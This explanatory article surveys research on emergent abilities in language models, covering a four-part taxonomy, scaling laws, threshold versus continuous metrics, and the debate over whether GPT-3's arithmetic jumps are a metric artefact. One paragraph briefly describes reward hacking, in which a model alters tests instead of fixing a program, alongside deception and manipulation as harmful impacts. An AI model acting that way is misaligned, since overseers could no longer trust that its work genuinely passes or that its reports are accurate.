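# A taxonomy of emergent abilities in language models: origins, manifestations, impacts and strategies

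## The four-part taxonomy and the terms it uses

The term "emergent ability" most commonly means an ability that large language models have, that small ones lack, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the term this meaning. Researchers have since disagreed about whether such abilities are real, what produces them and how predictable they are. The dispute matters because developers commit to the cost of a large model before they see what it can do. If abilities appear without warning, tests on smaller models give little assurance about which useful or dangerous abilities the larger one will have.

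In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) surveyed this research and sorted it into four groups. Origins are the proposed causes of emergent abilities, and manifestations are the abilities themselves. Impacts are their good and bad effects, and strategies are ways to predict, evaluate and mitigate them. Understanding the taxonomy requires knowing a handful of machine learning terms, several of which are important to the dispute.

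### Models, scale and loss

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce a whole answer, the software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

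The model produces the probabilities through a long calculation, and the adjustable numbers in it are called parameters. Large models have billions of them. During the long first stage of training, called pre-training, an algorithm works through an enormous body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody writes rules for addition or French verbs into the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed", since engineers design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm.

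Pre-training loss is the average error of the model's next-token predictions, so lower is better. The error for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. An average loss of 2.30 over a large sample of text corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

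Scale is the size of a training effort. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A common rule of thumb estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ tenfold in compute if one was trained on ten times as much text. The claim that larger models have an ability therefore means something slightly different under each measure, and some of the arguments about emergence depend on which measure a researcher uses.

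A scaling curve plots performance against scale. Its horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies scale by a constant factor. Velegkas (2026), in the lecture slides *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls the curve's behaviour very predictable when the vertical axis shows loss, and credits the finding to 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues. In its simplest form the relation is a power law, in which loss equals a constant times compute raised to a small negative power. If that power is −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent across the whole range. A developer can fit the curve to models trained with little compute and predict the loss of a model that will use much more.

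Loss, however, is an average over all the text in the sample, while people usually want a language model for particular tasks, such as adding numbers, translating or finding an error in a program. Scores on such tasks do not always improve as smoothly as the loss. Berti and colleagues treat this contrast between steady improvement in loss and abrupt improvement on some tasks as central to the subject.

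### Threshold and continuous metrics

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. A threshold metric gives no partial credit. The usual example is exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer in full. If the correct sum is 56,088, both 56,087 and a string of random letters score zero.

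Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, a 50 per cent chance per token produces a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per token, 11 per cent of answers are correct, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent are. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that most of the improvement in the score comes when per-token accuracy is already high. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo based a sceptical case about emergent abilities on this relation in 2023. A summary of their argument by a Stanford reading group, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), treats per-token accuracy as the underlying quantity and attributes the jump to discontinuous metrics.

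Multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, though a less obvious one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, regardless of the size of its lead. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, so a flat line at that level means the test has detected no ability.

A continuous metric changes gradually with the model's output probabilities. Two examples are loss on the correct answer and the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the right answer. If a model raises the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.3 to 0.4, its Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.36, but its accuracy stays at zero because the wrong answer is still more probable.

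The continuous metric is no truer than the threshold metric, because the two serve different purposes. An accountant who uses a model to add up a column needs the right total, so the threshold metric suits him, and a model that comes close more often is no more useful to him. The continuous metric registers near misses, so it is better for judging whether a family of models is making progress towards the right total.

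### Two meanings of "emergent ability"

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that large collections of simple parts behave in ways that can't be predicted from knowledge of the parts. The idea entered the study of language models through a statement that Velegkas quotes: "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior".

In the scale sense of the term, abilities emerge as the size of the training effort increases. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This can make its appearance unpredictable. If every small model performs at chance, extrapolating from their scores predicts chance performance for larger models too, so the later rise comes as a surprise. Google's summary of the paper describes performance as staying close to random until a model is large enough.

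If an ability is absent in small models, it follows only that the plotted score could not have predicted its appearance in larger ones. A different score for the same answers may already be changing across the small models, and a researcher who had plotted that score might have predicted the ability. Whether an ability is emergent in the scale sense therefore depends on the test and the set of models used, and the classification can change if researchers use a different test or train models of intermediate size.

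The two conditions do not require an ability to appear suddenly. It could be missing at one billion parameters, present at a hundred billion and improve gradually in between. Yet most discussion assumes a jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the claim in the field's literature as one about capabilities that arrive both suddenly and unexpectedly. Physicists call an abrupt change in behaviour under a smoothly changing control variable a phase transition. Such a change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. A gradual change can also surprise people if nobody was measuring it. Researchers also use the term phase transition for models, where the variable may be size, the mix of training data or training time.

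"Emergent ability" also has a much wider meaning, the implicit sense, which covers any ability or behaviour that develops in training without anyone training for it directly, whatever the size of the model. CSET says that every ability a neural network attains is emergent in this sense, because people design only its architecture and training algorithm. No scaling curve is needed to establish this kind of emergence. The implicit sense applies to "emergent misalignment", the broad harmful behaviour that follows from training a model on a narrow flawed task, and to much of the discussion of emergent deception.

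Berti and colleagues discuss the scale sense at length, along with older definitions by the philosopher George Henry Lewes and the physicist John Hopfield, then switch to the implicit sense in their seventh section. The two senses require different evidence. If someone showed that a jump in arithmetic scores came entirely from the metric, there would be no case for calling arithmetic emergent in the scale sense. It would still be emergent in the implicit sense, because nobody set out to train the model to do arithmetic. A reader who misses this shift in the literature may mistake an objection to emergence in the scale sense for an objection to the implicit sense, or take the many examples of implicit emergence as support for the scale sense.

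### The entries of the taxonomy

The taxonomy has thirteen entries. The right-hand column below explains each in plain words.

| Group | Entry | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Scale | More parameters, data or compute as the cause of new abilities |
| | Training dynamics and loss thresholds | The course of learning, and the level of pre-training loss at which an ability appears |
| | Task complexity | The difficulty of the test questions and the mixture of easy and hard ones |
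| | Metric artefacts | Jumps that come from the scoring rule |
| Manifestations | In-context learning | Doing a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt |
| | Symbolic abstraction | Handling a pattern apart from the particular items that fill it |
| | Reasoning enhanced by reinforcement learning | Longer and more reliable reasoning after further training with rewards |
| | Agents | Models that use tools and act over many steps |
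| Impacts | Positive | Useful abilities and their applications |
| | Harmful | Deception, manipulation, reward hacking |
| Strategies | Predictive metrics and proxy tasks | Early signs of an ability that a model does not yet show |
| | Quantisation trade-offs | What a model loses when engineers compress it |
| | AI safety | Evaluation, safeguards and oversight |

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from the prompt, the text that the user provides, without any change to its parameters. For example, a user might give a model three invented words with their plurals, then a fourth word alone, and the model supplies a plural that fits. The ability attracted attention because pre-training only trains a model to predict the next token, and learning a rule from three examples seems rather different.

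Symbolic abstraction is closely related to this. The sequences "ga ti ga" and "li na li" have the same form, in which the third syllable repeats the first. A model that is given these examples and continues "wo fe" with "wo" has applied the form to new syllables. The philosophical question is whether a network trained on statistical regularities can learn to use such rules.

The entry on reasoning involves two techniques, chain of thought and reinforcement learning. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model produces outputs, a test or another model assigns each a reward, and the algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends on a correct final answer, training tends to favour chains of thought that lead to one. Berti and colleagues extend their survey from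 ordinary language models to what they call large reasoning models, which combine reinforcement learning with search when answering.

It is hard to tell from a single attempt at each question whether such training creates an ability or makes an existing one dependable. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If attempts at a question are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5 per cent chance on one attempt would score so low that it seemed barely able to do the task, yet it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in fifty attempts.

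An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model produces an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next instruction. An agent's abilities therefore depend on the tools and the surrounding software as well as on the size of the model, which makes the scale sense of emergence hard to apply to agents.

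One of the harmful impacts is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests may alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Berti and colleagues connect this sort of harmful behaviour with the growth of autonomous reasoning. They claim that the developments that make systems more useful also make deception and manipulation possible, and they call for better evaluation and for regulatory oversight.

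The group of strategies is more mixed. A proxy task is an easier or more finely graded test whose results track those of a harder one, so progress on it gives early evidence of an ability not yet visible in the harder test. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer binary digits (bits), which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 at 4 bits. Quantisation matters for emergence because an ability present in the full model may weaken or vanish in the compressed version, which may be the one people use. The safety entry covers the evaluation and control of dangerous behaviour.

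The original table has three columns beside each entry, for findings and mechanism, implications and applications, and limitations and challenges. For metric artefacts, the mechanism is that an all-or-nothing score turns steady gains into a late jump, as the arithmetic of ten-token answers shows. One implication is that researchers should report a continuous metric alongside the threshold one. The limitation is that the explanation may not account for everything, such as a jump that remains after the metric is changed.

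The kind of claim in each column varies by row. For an origin, the mechanism is a proposed cause of emergence. For quantisation, it is how a compression technique works, and for agents it is closer to a description of how someone assembles the system. The layout makes the entries easy to compare, but it doesn't show that some are contested hypotheses about why abilities appear while others describe ordinary engineering.

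### Selection of papers and later versions

Berti and colleagues found their papers through a keyword search on Google Scholar and list them in two further tables. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell put the total at around a hundred. Because a keyword search selects by wording, it picks up papers on emergent abilities by both sceptics and believers, but is more likely to miss work that examines the same curves under another name. The number of papers behind an entry is therefore a poor guide to how strong the evidence for it is.

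The survey has also changed since it was first posted on 28 February 2025. A second version followed on 14 March, and the listing gives no journal or conference. The table is in the February text and in an HTML copy that appears to derive from the March text. A later revision cites work from 2026, so it dates from that year or later. It goes straight from the safety section to the conclusion and appears to omit the table. It also adopts a test for emergence based on a model's internal mechanisms, which shifts attention away from the shape of the scaling curve.

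The taxonomy reflects how three researchers divided the field in early 2025, and they seem to have given it up since. It is useful mostly for its first group, which brings together explanations that usually appear in separate papers.

### Four explanations of one curve

Suppose a developer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and tests them on multiple-choice questions with four options. The first four models score about 25 per cent, and the fifth scores 60 per cent.

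If scale is the origin, the fifth model is the first one large enough to have the ability, and the other four lack it entirely. If training dynamics are the origin, the fifth model is the first whose pre-training loss fell below some critical level, and a smaller model that reached the same loss after longer training should do about as well. Learning can change late in training, as in grokking, where a model fits its training data early and begins to generalise to new cases only much later.

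If task complexity explains the jump, the same data should be examined by question difficulty. The benchmark may contain easy questions on which the middle-sized models improve and hard ones on which they get worse, which would keep the average flat until performance on both kinds improves together. If the jump is a metric artefact, the probability assigned to the correct option was already rising across the first four models, even though their accuracy did not show it.

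These explanations call for different checks. A researcher can plot the scores against loss instead of compute, sort the questions by difficulty, or score the same answers again with a continuous metric. The results may favour different explanations for different tasks, and two explanations may each account for part of a single jump, since larger models also tend to reach lower loss. But the more of a jump one explanation accounts for, the less is left for the others to explain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as divided in this way, between advocates of emergence who regard a capability as unlocked at a specific scale and researchers who explain the breakthroughs differently. The four "origins" are therefore better read as rival explanations of one observation than as four sources that contribute to it.

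## The view that abilities appear at a threshold of scale

The scale explanation is a literal reading of the scaling curve, in which a model gains an ability because it has become large enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities this way but notes that critics dispute whether they appear suddenly. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns models that are now long outdated.

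### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

The best-known example comes from GPT-3, a family of eight models that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the eight differed in parameters and compute but hardly in data. For each arithmetic task, the researchers generated 2,000 random problems, put 50 solved examples in the prompt (a method called few-shot prompting), and accepted only exact answers. The table lists the scores alongside compute figures from Wei and colleagues.

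| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5% | 8.4% |
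| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | 80.4% |

On three-digit addition, the 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 18 of the 2,000 problems, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 168 and the largest solved 1,608. The main text of the OpenAI paper gives the last score as 80.2 per cent, but its appendix and *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) give 80.4. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests errors in calculation more than in recall.

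Over the same range of models, pre-training loss followed a power law with only small deviations. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters multiplied compute by about 14. With an exponent of −0.05, that increase would lower the loss by about 12 per cent, but the addition score rose almost tenfold.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. One of their examples was Gopher, a DeepMind family whose smaller models scored below 30 per cent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 per cent. Another was a Google family that wrote computer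 programs. The share of its programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way.

The GPT-3 figures are weaker evidence for a sharp threshold than they look on a graph. OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8 to 80 per cent might have been gradual. Two-digit addition was already improving at 2.7 billion parameters, so a researcher who had seen only the seven smaller models could reasonably have guessed that larger models would be able to do longer sums, though probably not at what size.

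### How Wei and colleagues compared models

Wei and colleagues collected similar curves for GPT-3, Gopher, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted scores against training compute and again against parameters. The two sets of curves had similar shapes because most developers increased compute roughly in proportion to parameters. Chinchilla was an exception, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but about the same compute. Wei and colleagues did not plot scores against the amount of training data, since many model families used the same amount at every size.

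"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" sorts the abilities into two classes. The first is few-shot tasks that only larger models can do. The second is methods of prompting or further training that do not help, or do harm, until the model is large enough. For example, instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. In an early experiment, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 100 billion.

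Perhaps the best example for the view that abilities appear at a threshold of scale is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when its prompt included one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested that a model that reads text in both directions might do better. Google then trained PaLM, which kept GPT-3's basic left-to-right design. PaLM stayed near chance at 62 billion parameters but rose above it at 540 billion, so a larger model of the same general kind overcame what had seemed to be a limit of the design.

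Wei and colleagues also gave reasons to expect thresholds. A problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about as many layers, and a test of factual knowledge may need enough parameters to store the facts. Their results were mixed on the objection that threshold metrics produce the jumps. Loss on six emergent tasks was already falling among models whose scores were flat, but on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit.

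According to Wei and colleagues, the scale at which an ability appears depends on how the model is built, and better methods can lower it. On 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, PaLM with 62 billion did better than chance. That PaLM model had used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

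### The list of 137 abilities

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists each ability with the model in which it first appeared. It consists of 67 tasks from BIG-bench (a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers), 51 subjects from MMLU, 7 tasks from individual papers, and 12 methods of prompting or training.

The count of 137 reflects how benchmarks divide up their questions more than how many separate abilities models acquired. For example, high-school microeconomics and high-school macroeconomics count as two abilities. The MMLU subjects also share a format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in that format. If they are right, dozens of entries may record much the same change.

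The listed model sizes are also rough. 44 MMLU subjects are listed as emerging in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but the next smaller Chinchilla in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, so the thresholds could lie anywhere in that tenfold range. Three BIG-bench tasks are listed as emerging in the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, the smallest in its family, so their inclusion depends on a comparison with other families, which were trained on different data.

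For BIG-bench, two co-authors classified all 210 tasks by hand, since "near-random" has no exact boundary. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

The BIG-bench authors had tried to replace such judgements with two formulas, which Zhao and colleagues later reused. Both start from the improvement I, the difference between the best and worst scores in a family, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. They then compare I with the changes in score from each model to the next larger one:

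- linearity = I ÷ √(mean of the squared changes)
- breakthroughness = I ÷ √(median of the squared changes)

If eight models improve in seven equal steps, linearity and breakthroughness both equal 7. A single large jump raises the mean of the squared changes, which lowers linearity. It barely affects the median, so breakthroughness becomes large. For three-digit addition in GPT-3, the improvement is 80.25 percentage points and the median change is 0.25 points. Breakthroughness is therefore 321, and linearity is about 2.9.

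The score of 321 is less precise than it looks. The median change of 0.25 points is five problems out of 2,000, and a median change of ten problems would have halved the score. The formulas also use the order of the models but not the distance between them, so the fourteenfold gap before the largest GPT-3 counts as one step, the same as the doubling before it.

*Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced BIG-bench, reported high breakthroughness on tasks such as identifying figures of speech and naming chemical elements, but noted that partial credit smoothed many of the jumps. The distinction between linearity and breakthroughness was also useful for other models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared twelve tasks with high linearity and six with high breakthroughness. Accuracy on the twelve improved gradually, while accuracy on the six rose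 steeply once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1. In models of 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the perplexities of the right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. This is evidence of a real change in the models' probabilities, but the change is tied to loss, and it remains unclear whether size matters independently of loss.

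### Chain of thought as a scale effect

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user includes a few worked solutions in the prompt, was the main example of a method that worked only in large models. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, it beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only at about 10²³ operations of training compute, in a LaMDA model of 68 billion parameters. A plausible reason is that small models made too many mistakes, since errors compound over the steps of a solution.

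Already in 2022 the threshold depended on how the model had learned to write the steps. Training LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition helped even at 40 million parameters. Small models have since learned general mathematical reasoning from worked solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on chains of thought from its much larger model R1, and reported that it solved more than 80 per cent of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The threshold near 100 billion parameters applied to prompted models in 2022 and no longer holds for chain of thought in general.

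Reasoning can now also greatly change a model's score without changing its size. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested multiplication, requiring the first 15 significant digits to be correct. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 20 per cent without reasoning and 64 per cent with it. GPT-5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, rose from 14 per cent with minimal reasoning to 98 per cent with the maximum. These gains are comparable to GPT-3's jump in addition, but they come from computation done while the model answers.

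Small models have improved at plain addition too. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested models that had received no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. On simple sums, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 100 per cent, OLMo 2 with 7 billion scored 99, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion scored 98.5. This rules out a fixed threshold in parameters, but a threshold in compute is harder to rule out. Meta trained LLaMA 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb, training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as the largest GPT-3.

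### Thousands of models at once

The case for thresholds rests on a few well-known model families, each with a few sizes. Sun and Wang (2025) examined many more models, taken from a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to the revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they used 1,186 models with scores on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, and 4,569 models with scores on six harder ones. They fitted a curve relating size to score on each benchmark, adjusting for differences between architectures.

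Model size had a statistically significant effect on all twelve benchmarks, but the curves were continuous and often wavy or U-shaped. None showed a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond those sizes, gains became unpredictable, and scores on three of the harder benchmarks fell. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

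The result is strong evidence against a universal threshold. If an ability always appeared at, say, 60 billion parameters, the pattern should be visible across thousands of models on both sides of that size. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor basis for judging whether a model has a given ability.

It is much weaker evidence about single families, because pooling can hide jumps. Suppose ten families each jump from 25 to 60 per cent on a benchmark, at sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Their average rises in ten steps of 3.5 points, which looks gradual. An adjustment for architecture usually moves a family's whole curve up or down, which does not correct for differences in the size at which families jump. The statistical method also fits smooth curves by design, so it would tend to round off a sudden jump.

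The leaderboard models differ in more than size. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so the 4,569 entries represent far fewer independent training runs. Sun and Wang also found a significant gap between models with and without further training after pre-training. The falling scores among the largest models could therefore reflect differences in age, data or tuning rather than harm from size itself.

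A direct test of the claim about single families would require training models of closely spaced sizes with the same recipe and data. It would also need several training runs at each size, since Zhao and colleagues found that performance on the same small-scale task can improve smoothly or abruptly depending on the random seed, which sets a run's starting parameters and data order. They could do hundreds of runs only because their models were tiny. For larger models, they reset and retrained the upper layers of existing ones. Running the full test on models the size of GPT-3 would be too expensive.

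## The view that the choice of metric produces the jumps

GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 per cent on three-digit addition is a rise in fully correct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such a score can jump while the model improves steadily. On their account, the jump results from the researcher's choice of metric.

### From smooth loss to a sharp score

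The argument starts from the power law for loss. If N is the number of parameters, the average loss per token is

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative exponent, so the loss falls steadily as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and any smooth fall would do. Because the loss on a token is −ln p, the model's probability of producing the right token is

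p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long and the metric demands all of them. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy(N) ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two metrics behave as follows.

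| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact-match accuracy (p⁵) | Expected edits, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising p by 0.15 reduces the expected edit distance by 0.75 whatever the starting value of p, but the effect on exact-match accuracy depends on that value. When p rises from 0.20 to 0.35, accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.5 per cent, which looks flat on a graph. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, accuracy rises from 33 to 77 per cent.

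A small test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about 90 per cent of the time, and would need about 3,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If answers are five tokens long, that model already gets each token right about a quarter of the time, yet a reader of the graph would conclude that it cannot do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues treat this lack of resolution as a secondary cause of apparent emergence, along with the small number of large models that researchers test.

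The formula p^L does not cover multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single letter. Wei and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that the lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, at the point where the right option overtakes the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a definition that fits both cases, in which the model has a continuous hidden score and the benchmark measures how often that score exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the hidden scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 3. As their average rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the benchmark result is 0.1, 2, 16, 50 and 84 per cent.

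### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned versions, using the four sizes then publicly available from OpenAI (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

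This is good evidence that the small models had some relevant skill, but weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with size. Four models are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. The four also did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where OpenAI's own results begin to climb.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-bench because they could not query most of the other models. They reasoned that if an ability is real, it should appear under any reasonable metric. To find candidates, they used an emergence score, which divides the improvement by the square root of the median squared change. This is the same measure as breakthroughness.

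If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total improvement is 85 points, in steps of 5, 10 and 70. The squares of these steps are 25, 100 and 4,900. Their median is 100, whose square root is 10. The emergence score is the total improvement divided by this root, which is 8.5. Four models that improved in equal steps would have an emergence score of 3.

At most five of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench produced emergent results by this score. Similarly, the emergent abilities on Wei's hand-made list appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92 per cent of them appeared under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

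The 92 per cent needs to be compared with how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If 80 per cent of all tasks used them, about 80 per cent of emergent abilities would appear under them even if metrics had nothing to do with emergence. Zhao and colleagues make a different mistake by treating the other 8 per cent as abilities that remain emergent once the metric problem is removed, because some of the other BIG-bench metrics are sharp too. ROUGE-L-Sum, for example, compares word sequences in the answer with those in reference texts, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues it fell steeply when the error rate rose slightly. The rescored LaMDA tasks are better evidence because they compare two metrics on the same task and model family, but Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks.

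In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network, but not that this happened in GPT-3 or PaLM.

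The claim became more modest between versions of the paper. The preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the conference version says it is "possibly responsible for some". Both add that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer stated the claim less carefully to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

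### The survey's objections

Berti and colleagues dispute nearly every step of this argument. They first object that token edit distance ignores the size of a number. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is off by 7,000, but one edit corrects it. They are right that this makes edit distance a poor measure of arithmetic skill. But the objection does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who needed to measure whether the outputs change gradually and never claimed that an answer one edit away is nearly as useful as the right one.

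The objection is more damaging if the early gains come from a different skill than the later ones. A small model can reduce its edit distance by learning that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits, or by getting the first digit right from the rough size of the numbers. It could improve steadily this way without learning to carry. A smooth curve would then combine progress in two different skills, and the ability to carry might still have appeared suddenly.

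Berti and colleagues also object to the graph that showed small models doing better than chance, because its vertical axis is logarithmic. On that axis, a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 takes up no more space than a rise from 1 to 10. They are right that the jump in accuracy has not "evaporated", as Schaeffer and colleagues put it in their captions. But a logarithmic axis is the right one for this question. The logarithm of p^L is L times the logarithm of p, so the axis removes the distortion that the exponent introduces and lets a reader see whether any sharp change remains.

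They also complain that the paper claims only a "qualitative" match between its formula and the data, without error bounds or statistical tests. OpenAI's published scores for three-digit addition allow a rough numerical check. If each sum has three digits and each digit counts as one token, p is the cube root of the exact-match score.

| Parameters | Exact-match accuracy | Implied accuracy per digit |
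|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 0.11 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.18 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 0.20 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 0.44 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.93 |

The correction removes much of the jump, but the curve still bends. Implied accuracy per digit gained less than 0.1 while the models grew 54-fold, then more than doubled when they doubled in size. A power law for loss fitted through the 125-million and 6.7-billion models would predict an exact-match score of about 3 per cent for the largest GPT-3, whatever the length of the answer. This check is crude, because many of the sums have four digits, a failure to carry can spoil two digits at once, and the smallest model got only three problems right. But no plausible allowance for those three problems brings the prediction near the observed 80 per cent. The objection succeeds here, because p^L with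 a single power law does not reproduce the best-known example of emergence.

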